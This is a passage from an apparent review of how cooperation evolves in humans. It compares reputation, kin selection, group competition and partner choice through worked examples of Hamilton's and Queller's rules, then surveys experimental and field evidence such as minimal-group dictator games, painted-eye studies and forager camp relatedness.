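Researchers can often observe what people do but not what strategy they follow. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* describes a version of the rule that uses only behaviour. It replaces relatedness with the covariance between partners' behaviour, divided by the variance of that behaviour. This version describes selection on behaviour within one generation, and the next generation may not inherit the change.

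The distinction matters under reputation because discriminators sometimes refuse to help. Suppose discriminators make up 25 per cent of the same well-mixed group. They earn 0.70 on average and defectors earn 0.50, so discriminators spread. Now suppose a researcher watches one round, in which everyone is once a donor and once a recipient. The people who helped earned 0.25 on average and those who refused earned 0.60. Refusers did better partly because some of them were discriminators who had met a known defector, avoided the cost of helping and kept their good name. The researcher would conclude that helping is a disadvantage, although the strategy that produces it is spreading. Observing each person over many rounds, and recording whom they refused, avoids this mistake.

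### Who benefits

Authors who agree on all of these sums still classify reputation differently. Lehmann and Keller (2006), in *The evolution of cooperation and altruism*, share West and colleagues' distinction between direct and indirect benefits, and call help cooperation if it raises the actor's own number of offspring and altruism if it lowers it. Help can evolve, they argue, if at least one of four conditions holds:

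- the act benefits the actor directly
- the actor has information about how partners are likely to behave in repeated interactions
- relatives interact preferentially
- the gene for helping goes with a visible trait, as in a greenbeard

Indirect reciprocity meets the second condition, and so does direct reciprocity. For Lehmann and Keller the main difference between the two is whether the information comes from other people or from one's own dealings. Their condition for reputation is

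(chance of another round) × q × (how strongly donors respond to reputation) × b > c.

If the chance of another round is 0.9 and q is 0.6, a full response gives 2.7, above the cost of 1. If donors respond only 0.3 times as strongly, the result falls to 0.81 and cooperation fails, even though the information is just as good.

The argument for this classification is that it determines whether a helper makes a lasting sacrifice. In the worked example she doesn't, because a discriminator earns 0.8 more than a defector even at zero relatedness.

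The classification is less useful for predicting what would happen if conditions changed. Gossip, a long acquaintance and a share in the proceeds of a hunt all raise the helper's own reproduction, but hiding reputation records would affect only help that depends on gossip. Group competition is also not one of the four conditions. In this scheme, it has to work through benefits to the helper or to relatives, so an investigator has to examine separately whether contests between groups matter.

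### Assortment as the common cause

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple explanation for altruism*, divide each person's payoff into what comes from their own behaviour and what comes from the behaviour of the people they meet, which they call the interaction environment. In the worked example, a discriminator gets −0.7 from their own behaviour and 2.5 from the interaction environment, while a defector gets 0 and 1.0. Discriminators spread because they gain 1.5 more than defectors from their environment, which outweighs the 0.7 they lose through their own behaviour.

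Fletcher and Doebeli regard this difference as the basic requirement for altruism. Kinship can produce it, but it can also arise among people who share no genes for helping. Their account applies the same calculation to relatives, reciprocators and members of helpful groups, so nobody has to decide in advance which of them matters. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith making a similar point, that the familiar mechanisms are different ways of bringing like together with like. Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness?*, points out that Fletcher and Doebeli's approach changes the concept of altruism, so that reciprocal help now counts as altruistic. The disagreement with West and colleagues is therefore partly about how to define altruism.

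Partner choice produces assortment without kinship, reputation or groups. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, simulated pairs of players who play repeatedly and can leave after any round. Players who leave, or whose pair breaks up by chance, go into a common pool and get a new partner at random. They know nothing about the new partner's past. One successful strategy defects in the first round with a new partner, cooperates from then on, and leaves if the partner does not. It has to start with a defection because otherwise a cheat could exploit each new partner once and move on.

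Suppose that half the population follows this strategy, half always defects, and 20 per cent of pairs break up by chance after each round. Two cooperators stay together for five rounds on average, and a cooperator and a defector for 1.8. At any moment, 74 per cent of cooperators have a cooperating partner, compared with 26 per cent of defectors. The difference, 0.47, is close to the relatedness of full siblings. With b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator earns about 2.2 a round and a defector about 0.6.

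Across the benefits and break-up rates that Graser and colleagues tried, average cooperation was 42 per cent higher when people could leave, though they note that the exact figure depends on the range they chose. The increase was partly because populations escaped from universal defection sooner when leaving was possible.

An investigator who measured only how similar partners are in such a population could mistake partner choice for kinship. Shuffling the newborns would not change the similarity, because new partners already come from a random pool. Hiding records would not change it either, because nobody uses them. To test for partner choice, the investigator can forbid people to leave their partners. If partner choice is responsible for the similarity, cooperators will then be no more likely than defectors to have a cooperating partner.

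### Assortment as a result

Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, agree that every mechanism for cooperation leads to assortment of cooperation and defection, but argue that "assortment itself is not a mechanism". For them, assortment is a result, and explaining cooperation requires finding what produces it. They distinguish kin selection, group selection and spatial selection, in which cooperators prevail by forming clusters, without competition between groups. They restrict kin selection to cases in which individuals recognise relatives and treat them differently, whereas West and colleagues also include help that reaches relatives only because families stay near home.

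One of their examples shows why knowing who meets whom may not be enough to tell whether helping is favoured. Suppose a large population lives on a regular network, each person has four neighbours, and payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction. If people die at random and their neighbours compete for the empty places according to payoff, helping is favoured when b/c exceeds 4, so it spreads with b = 5 and c = 1. If instead people with high payoffs reproduce first and each child replaces a random neighbour, helping is not favoured however large the benefit. The network and the game are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the replacement rule.

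Nowak and colleagues also object that relatedness, in the broad sense, becomes a quantity that theorists can adjust to fit each new case. Supporters of kin selection can reply that r has a definite value in any given model, and that Taylor's correction for competition between relatives handles effects like the one in the network. But two populations with the same corrected value of r may react differently to an intervention, so Nowak and colleagues' question of what causes the assortment is more useful to an investigator choosing a test.

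Nowak's 2006 list of five mechanisms for cooperation leaves out partner choice and gives no guidance on cases where two mechanisms operate together. One view is that human behaviour always involves direct or indirect reciprocity, so a complete theory of it would have to combine these with spatial selection.

### Are kin selection and group selection the same?

The debate about equivalence is narrower than the debate about mechanisms and mainly concerns kin selection and group selection. Those who consider the two equivalent point out that both divide the same covariance. In the first case of the two villages, the group method gives 18 − 8 = 10 points. The kin method uses the relatedness of 0.36 to find the helpers' advantage of 0.8, then multiplies that advantage by the variance in type (0.25) and divides by the average payoff (2), which also gives 10 points. *Price's equation made clear*,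 by Andy Gardner, concludes that the long dispute between the two schools was largely over nothing.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, show how to translate between two other descriptions. One lists how many offspring an individual of each type has in each kind of group, such as 3 for a helper and 4 for a defector in the first village. The other lists the group's total offspring (320) and the helpers' share of them (75 per cent). Each can be calculated from the other, so they contain the same information. Neither specifies how groups form in the next generation, which is needed to predict anything beyond one generation. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between the two because each makes some facts easier to see.

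Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, report that most biologists accept the equivalence of kin and multilevel selection. They note that it holds only if a group's success means the average reproduction of its members, not the number of new groups it founds, and if each individual belongs to only one group. The kin method does not need the second condition.

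Van Veelen argued in 2020 that Hamilton's rule can get the direction of selection wrong. Whether it does depends on how one defines the benefit b and the cost c. If they are the payoffs of a single act, with b = 5, c = 1 and relatedness r = 0, the rule predicts that discriminators never spread, but they do once they exceed one sixth of the population. Defenders of the rule usually define b and c by regression, as the slopes that best fit the data. The rule is then always right about the direction of selection.

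In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) shows that one can derive a separate rule from every statistical model of how traits affect reproduction, provided that the model includes a constant and an effect of the individual's own trait. All of these rules, including one that ignores partners altogether, give the correct direction of selection for every population. He therefore argues that always being correct is not enough to justify a rule, and that the one to use is the rule whose costs and benefits stay constant when the composition of the population changes.

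In the worked example, each person can be treated as playing both roles with the same partner, since this does not change the average payoffs. Two discriminators then earn 4 each, a discriminator who meets a defector loses 0.4 on average while the defector gains 2, and two defectors earn nothing. The standard regression, which has no term for the combination of types, gives being a discriminator a cost of 0.16 when 10 per cent of the population are discriminators. At 50 per cent the cost is −0.8, which is a gain. The game is the same in both cases, so the change in the estimated cost reflects the mix of types in the population.

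A rule with an extra term for two discriminators meeting solves the problem. Being a discriminator costs 0.4, having one as a partner brings 2, and the combination adds 2.4. If x is the share of discriminators, van Veelen's formula becomes

2r + 2.4 × [x + r(1 − x)] > 0.4.

With unrelated partners (r = 0), the rule gives x > 1/6, the threshold found earlier. When discriminators are very rare (x close to 0), it gives r > 1/11, the relatedness they needed to start spreading. The same constants describe both how kinship starts cooperation and how reputation takes over. Van Veelen calls the version with this extra term Queller's rule, because Queller's 1985 formula also includes a term for joint effects. The earlier calculation could omit that term because it counted acts of help, whose costs and benefits can simply be added together.

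Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, agrees that the standard regression yields no new predictions, because a researcher must know how the trait changed before fitting it. But he notes that van Veelen's method does not predict the outcome either. Its advantage is that its terms describe the interaction meaningfully.

Van Veelen and colleagues compared Price's equation to the footballers' joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner answers the charge that such equations are empty by arguing that they define selection and are not meant to predict it, just as a child learning football needs to be told how a team wins. But an investigator who already knows that discriminators are spreading wants to know why, and a definition does not explain that.

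Queller argued that the kin selection and group selection approaches have the same limitations, and *Queller's separation condition explained and defended* supports his analysis against criticism from van Veelen and colleagues. *The inclusive fitness controversy* accepts that the regression form of Hamilton's rule covers all natural selection, including cases where r is zero, and concludes that people can reasonably disagree about what, if anything, the rule explains.

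Few researchers now reject the equivalence outright. Of the 94 studies that Martins and Nomura reviewed, 68 discussed it. Twelve accepted it without qualification, three rejected it, and 53 accepted it only in some cases or denied that it settles the explanation. One person classified all the studies, and the search covered only papers with "model" in the title or keywords, so the exact numbers could change. But the main disagreement now seems to be about what follows from the equivalence.

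The equivalence settles very little about reputation. In a single well-mixed population, there are no groups to compare and relatedness is zero, so both methods show only that discriminators have more offspring than defectors.

### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Good for | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Price's split | Measuring how much of a change goes with differences between groups | Whether a process between groups caused it |
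| Contextual analysis | Checking whether the people around someone affect their success | Whether groups outgrow or replace one another |
| Hamilton's rule with relatedness | Working out whether unconditional help can spread | Whether help that depends on a record can spread |
| Queller's rule | Detecting extra help for helpers, even among unrelated people | Whether reputation, direct reciprocity or a label directs the help |
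| Rules with an interaction term | Finding thresholds that hold for any mix of types | Where the payoffs come from |

An investigator who knows people's types and who helped whom can calculate both relatedness and Queller's coefficient. If people help whoever they meet, the two are equal. In the two villages of unconditional helpers, both are 0.36. In the mixed group of discriminators and defectors, relatedness is 0 and Queller's coefficient is 0.43. A gap like this means that donors choose whom to help. They may be going by reputation, but they could also be recognising kin, responding to a greenbeard or repaying past favours. The investigator can measure how much of the gap depends on reputation by hiding recipients' records while still letting people recognise kin and remember past partners.

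## Evidence from experiments and field studies on people

Researchers using a model can hide records, stop contests or shuffle newborns and then run the model again. In experiments with people, they can usually change only what participants know about one another, and in field studies they have to work with the groups and families they find. Even so, reputation-based cooperation, group competition and kin selection lead to different predictions.

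| Mechanism | What the data should show | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | People help more when others will hear of it, and help those with a good record more than those with a bad one | Experiments that make acts public or private and show or hide the recipient's past |
| Kin selection | Help follows relatedness, even when nobody is watching and the relative has a bad name | Records of who lives with whom and who helps whom |
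| Group competition | Groups differ in how much their members help, the differences last, and they affect which groups survive or spread | Comparisons of neighbouring groups over generations |

Group competition works by changing which groups survive, so the theory does not directly predict a single choice in a laboratory. Experiments therefore provide evidence mainly about reputation, and field studies mainly about group competition and kin selection.

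Many experiments exclude kinship by assigning strangers to "minimal groups". For example, participants say which of several paintings they prefer, and the experimenter puts them in a Klee group or a Kandinsky group. The members have no shared past and never talk, so any favouritism between them must come from the label.

### When both sides know they share a group

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues argued that people expect fellow members of any group to return their help, and that they favour insiders to protect their own reputation. But people might also favour insiders because they care more about them.

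Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, separated concern for reputation from care for one's own group with a dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say. Every dictator knew the recipient's group, but the recipient knew the dictator's group in only one of two conditions. Dictators who care about members of their own group should favour them in both conditions, while those protecting their reputation have no reason to favour them when the recipient can't tell that the money came from a fellow member. Dictators favoured their own group only when both players knew each other's group.

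Mifune and Yamagishi (2015), in *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation*, found the same pattern among 92 non-students playing a prisoner's dilemma, which works like a donation game in which both players are donors. Favouritism was stronger among people who were more afraid of being judged badly. Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune, in *Trait Negative Reputational Concerns Among In-Group Members and In-Group Favoritism*, found a similar link among 176 people making hypothetical choices. But Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, report that a 2024 study failed to reproduce it, so the link with personality is weaker evidence than the effect of shared knowledge.

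When two people know they belong to the same group, they may also favour each other for reasons other than reputation. *Beyond Reciprocity* describes three experiments with trust games, in which one player can entrust money to another, who may return some of it. Participants knew exactly how often members of each group had repaid trust, and the rate was the same for both. They still trusted members of their own group more, especially when they believed those members knew of the shared membership. Stronger favouritism when both sides know they share a group therefore doesn't prove that people are seeking a return. People may find helping more satisfying when they know their partner recognises them as a fellow member.

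Expectations seem to matter when people depend on each other's choices. In *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026) had 287 people in Japan play a game in which two players earn 200 yen each if both cooperate. A player who doesn't cooperate earns 100 yen whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone earns nothing. Cooperating therefore earns more on average if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate.

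| Partner | Cooperated | Expected the partner to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 78% | 81% |
| Stranger of unknown group | 71% | 71% |
| Outsider | 66% | 67% |

People who expected more from insiders also cooperated more with them, while a separate measure of how much they cared about each partner's earnings did not predict favouritism. Imagawa and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit parochial altruism as Choi and Bowles modelled it, which would lead people to refuse outsiders whatever they expected of them. But participants stated their expectations after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choices. A player in this game also loses nothing by cooperating if the partner cooperates too, so the experiment tests trust more than costly help.

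In their meta-analysis *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) found modest favouritism overall, with cooperation 0.32 standard deviations higher towards insiders than towards outsiders. If choices are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person facing an insider would be more generous than one facing an outsider about 59 per cent of the time. The gap was 0.19 in games such as the dictator game, where the recipient cannot affect the giver's earnings, and 0.42 where players depended on each other. It was also larger when both sides knew they shared a group. These differences support Yamagishi's account, but the gap of 0.19 suggests that some favouritism remains even when givers can expect no return within the game.

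### Painted eyes

If people help members of their group to protect their own reputations, a hint that someone is watching might have the same effect as both sides knowing they share a group. Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010) tested this in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism*, using only the condition in which favouritism had been absent, where the recipient doesn't know the dictator's group.

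In the first experiment, 84 students each had 900 yen and could give 100, 300 or 450 of it to a recipient. Every student's computer displayed a drawing of eyes in the style of a kabuki actor's make-up. When the recipient was an insider, 64 per cent split the money equally, compared with 43 per cent when the recipient was an outsider. Because everyone saw the eyes, the experiment could not show that they caused the difference.

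The second experiment added a control condition with a picture of a green field and let participants divide the money however they liked. Among the 140 students in the analysis, those who saw eyes favoured insiders (p = 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time if group membership made no difference). Those who saw the field showed no significant preference (p = 0.55). The eyes increased the share of students who gave an insider at least half, but they did not increase giving overall, and the rise in the average gift to insiders was not statistically significant.

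This experiment rules out kinship as an explanation, because the groups were arbitrary, and a general increase in generosity, because giving did not rise overall. But it does not rule out fear of punishment. Mifune and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists think competition between groups made people inclined to punish those who break norms. People would then have good reason to behave well towards insiders when watched, because insiders do most of the punishing. *An eye-like painting enhances the expectation of a good reputation* addresses this possibility.

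In that experiment, people who saw painted eyes again gave more, and their questionnaire answers linked the increase to an expected reward, not fear of punishment. However, they answered after deciding, so their answers may reflect how they explained their gifts to themselves.

The evidence for the eyes effect is also fragile. The key results in both of Mifune and colleagues' experiments fall close to the usual cut-off of p = 0.05. In two later dictator games, pictures of eyes did not significantly change the number of coins people left for the next participant. Experiments that put a real reputation at stake therefore deserve more weight.

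### Reputation across the group boundary

Yamagishi's account implies that a good reputation matters only among members of one's own group. Romano, Balliet and Wu (2017), in *Unbounded indirect reciprocity*, tested this in five online studies. Participants could give away up to 100 lottery tickets or put them into a common pool. In some conditions, people they would meet later could learn what they had done, directly or through gossip.

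| Study | Participants | Game | Tickets given, reputation at stake | Tickets given, no reputation at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 619 | Dictator game | 34.6 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 607 | Common pool | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 613 | Dictator game | 38.5 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 360 | Prisoner's dilemma | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 615 | Prisoner's dilemma | 45.4 | 40.7 |

Reputation increased giving in every study, and the increase never depended significantly on whether insiders or outsiders were involved. The first four studies used minimal groups. The fifth used Republicans and Democrats, the day after Donald Trump's inaugural address in January 2017. Participants gave 45.8 tickets to members of their own party and 40.1 to members of the other, but the possibility of gossip raised both by similar amounts. Participants showed both favouritism and concern for reputation, and one did not explain the other.

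Tateishi and Imada list several later experiments in which group membership also made no difference to the effect of reputation. These results don't contradict the models of groups. In Masuda's model villages, outsiders never learn what an individual did, so only insiders can reward him. Romano and colleagues told participants that they would meet members of the other group again, which made outsiders' opinions matter. Whether the effect of reputation stops at the group's boundary therefore seems to depend on who hears the gossip and whom people will meet later, so a field researcher has to find out both.

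The five studies exclude kinship and show that people respond to an audience, but they don't show which benefit of a good reputation people seek. *The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes indirect reciprocity from reputation-based partner choice, in which observers choose helpers as partners because they expect to profit from working with them. Romano and colleagues assigned partners, so nobody could win a better one by being generous. But people may bring to the laboratory habits formed where generosity attracts friends, spouses and business partners. To separate these motives, an experimenter could let some observers reward helpers but not choose them, and let others choose partners but not give rewards. Partner choice also predicts that people will try to outdo one another's generosity, because each person needs to be more attractive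 than the alternatives.

### Does the recipient's record matter?

Under indirect reciprocity, people should also withhold help from those who have refused others, and experiments consistently find that they do. It is less clear whether people distinguish justified from unjustified refusals, as the standing and judging norms require.

Tateishi and Imada review evidence on whether people excuse someone for refusing to help a defector. In a 2001 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, donors treated people who had refused to help no differently when they could see whom those people had refused. In a 2009 experiment, donors could pay a small fee for this information, but those who took account of past behaviour were about twice as likely to consider only whether the recipient had helped as to also consider whom the recipient had refused. Other studies, however, found that people do excuse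 someone who has refused a defector.

Tateishi and Imada's experiment asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors in 16 imaginary cases from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). The cases varied in the donor's and recipient's groups, whether the donor gave, and whether the recipient had given in the past. Donors who refused a recipient who had given scored about 16 points lower than donors who refused one who had not. Donors who helped a recipient who had given scored about 4 points higher than donors who helped one who had not. The recipient's record affected ratings of helpers by about 6 points more when both parties were insiders, but for refusals the groups made no clear difference.

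People in this experiment, as in a similar earlier one, judged the refusal of a bad recipient as roughly neutral. In the static test, if helping always earns a good name and a neutral judgement does so half the time, a donor does better to help everyone, as happened under the standing norm when observers disagreed. With b = 5 and c = 1, a donor gains by discriminating only if refusals of bad recipients earn a good name more than 80 per cent of the time. If people do judge this way, a model that assumes the standing norm will overstate how well reputation protects cooperation.

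Ratings may be a poor guide to behaviour, though. Participants were more willing to give to donors who had refused a good recipient than to donors who had refused a bad one, even though they had rated the second group higher. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this. Since the choices were hypothetical, an experiment with real money would be a better test of the norm people follow.

### Punishment between two clans

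Results from minimal groups may not carry over to real groups, which have histories, marriages and disputes. Mifune and colleagues cite a 2003 study of groups whose members had dealt with each other face to face. In that study, it made no difference whether both sides knew they belonged to the same group.

An experiment published in 2006 recruited players from two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. One player had 10 kina and decided how much to give a second player, who had nothing. A third player had 5 kina and could spend 1 kina to reduce the first player's money by 3, or 2 kina to reduce it by 6. The third player decided how to respond to each possible gift before learning what the first player had done. The players knew one another's clans but not who the others were, and the experimenters varied which of the three belonged to the same clan.

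Punishers spent much more to protect victims in their own clan than victims in the other clan, whichever clan the offender came from. Offenders expected leniency from punishers in their own clan and kept more for themselves when facing one. The experimenters considered this pattern puzzling both for theories in which groups with better norms outlast others and for theories of individual selection.

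Because players were anonymous, punishers could not build a reputation with one another, which is evidence against the idea that they punished for an immediate reward from other players. The experiment does not rule out kinship, because members of a clan may be related and the experiment did not separate relatedness from membership. It also does not rule out habits learned in village life, where others know who stood up for whom. Goette, Huffman and Meier explain that studies of existing groups have this limitation because researchers cannot assign people to groups such as clans. They can assign people to minimal groups at random, and so can attribute any difference to membership itself.

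### Motives and origins

Participants in Romano and colleagues' first study gave away 28 of their 100 tickets even when nobody would learn of their choices. Making the choices public raised this by fewer than 7 tickets. Concern for reputation at the time of the choice therefore explains only part of their generosity.

One explanation for the rest is that people evolved, or learned, to behave as though others might find out. The weaker version of this idea is that concern for reputation can produce help even when no reputation is at stake, and the stronger version is that it accounts for all anonymous help, so that group competition isn't needed to explain any of it. The painted eyes support at most the weaker version. The remaining 28 tickets might equally reflect feelings that first evolved among relatives, or norms that spread because groups that had them did well.

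People's concern for their reputation need not have come from indirect reciprocity. If groups that punished wrongdoers displaced groups that didn't, members of the surviving groups would also have learned to be careful when watched. Experiments can show what motivates people today, but to work out how those motives arose, researchers need evidence about how groups and families have changed over generations.

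### Do more cooperative groups last longer?

Differences between groups are well established, but they don't by themselves favour group competition as the explanation, because reputation can also keep neighbouring villages at different stable norms without any contests between them. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports bargaining and punishment games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, and the populations differed greatly in how much people would pay to punish unfairness. Even within one population, the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, villages differ in how much people give in dictator games, and residents know which villages are generous.

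Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) asked whether neighbouring societies differ enough for competition between them to matter. They compared genetic differences with cultural differences estimated from the World Values Survey. On average, about 8 per cent of the cultural variation lay between neighbours, compared with about 0.5 per cent of the genetic variation. As with the two villages, this share takes the place of r in Hamilton's rule. With c = 1, unconditional help would therefore spread through cultural differences only if its benefit exceeded 12.5, and through genetic differences only if its benefit exceeded 200.

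This comparison is strong evidence against genetic competition between large societies, whose members often intermarry. Cultural differences can survive migration because newcomers adopt local customs. Even so, a benefit of 5 would fall well short of the requirement, and Akdeniz and van Veelen's cancellation effect would raise that requirement if groups mostly replaced their neighbours. Cultural competition seems more likely to spread norms that reputation or punishment already makes stable. Survey answers also measure beliefs, and people who hold those beliefs may not give costly help.

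Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used ethnographic records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups disappear. Between about 2 and 31 per cent of groups became extinct in each 25-year generation. Survivors of defeated groups usually scattered to live with friends and relatives elsewhere. From these rates, they concluded that a single beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through competition between groups. That is too slow to explain rapid social change, but fast enough to matter over the thousands of years in which human institutions developed.

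Group extinction rates show how fast competition between groups could work. To show that it favoured cooperation, researchers would also need evidence that the groups that disappeared were less cooperative than the survivors before their defeat. To learn whether differences between living groups last, they would need historical records or a second survey of the same villages a generation later.

Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew (2020) tested whether people cooperate more readily with groups whose culture resembles their own. They recorded the beliefs and cooperative attitudes of 759 people from nine clans in four herding peoples of Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. Cooperation was greater between groups with more similar cultures, which Handley and Mathew take as a sign that competition between cultural groups shaped norms of cooperation.

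Reputation could produce the same pattern. People with similar norms are more likely to agree about who has behaved well, and models with private opinions show that help between strangers depends on such agreement. A researcher could separate the explanations by comparing pairs of groups that are equally similar but differ in how much news passes between them. If cooperation is higher where more news passes, reputation is contributing to it. If cooperation depends only on similarity, cultural competition or simple familiarity could still explain it.

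### Relatives in forager camps

Kim Hill and colleagues (2011) studied 32 present-day foraging societies and found that most members of a camp were not genetically related. Parents, children and siblings generally made up less than a tenth of a camp, though brothers and sisters often stayed in the same camp as adults, and either sex might leave home. People lived by hunting and gathering for much of human history, and many theorists had supposed that their camps consisted mainly of kin.

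Suppose that a tenth of a person's campmates are close relatives with r = 1/2, another fifth are first cousins with r = 1/8, and the rest are unrelated. Average relatedness is then 0.075. With b = 5, br is about 0.38, less than the cost of 1, so kin selection could not favor helping campmates indiscriminately. Competition between relatives for the same food would lower br further. Low relatedness also weakens the case for genetic competition between camps.

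Kin selection could still operate in camps of mostly unrelated people, because foragers know who their relatives are and can favor them. Hill and colleagues' data also can't show whether unrelated campmates help one another because of reputation, repeated dealings or shared customs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need records of who gave what to whom, family trees, and people's opinions of one another. Comparing what people give to relatives with bad reputations and to unrelated people with good ones would be especially informative. Present-day foragers are also an imperfect guide to the past, since many now live on marginal land and trade with farmers.
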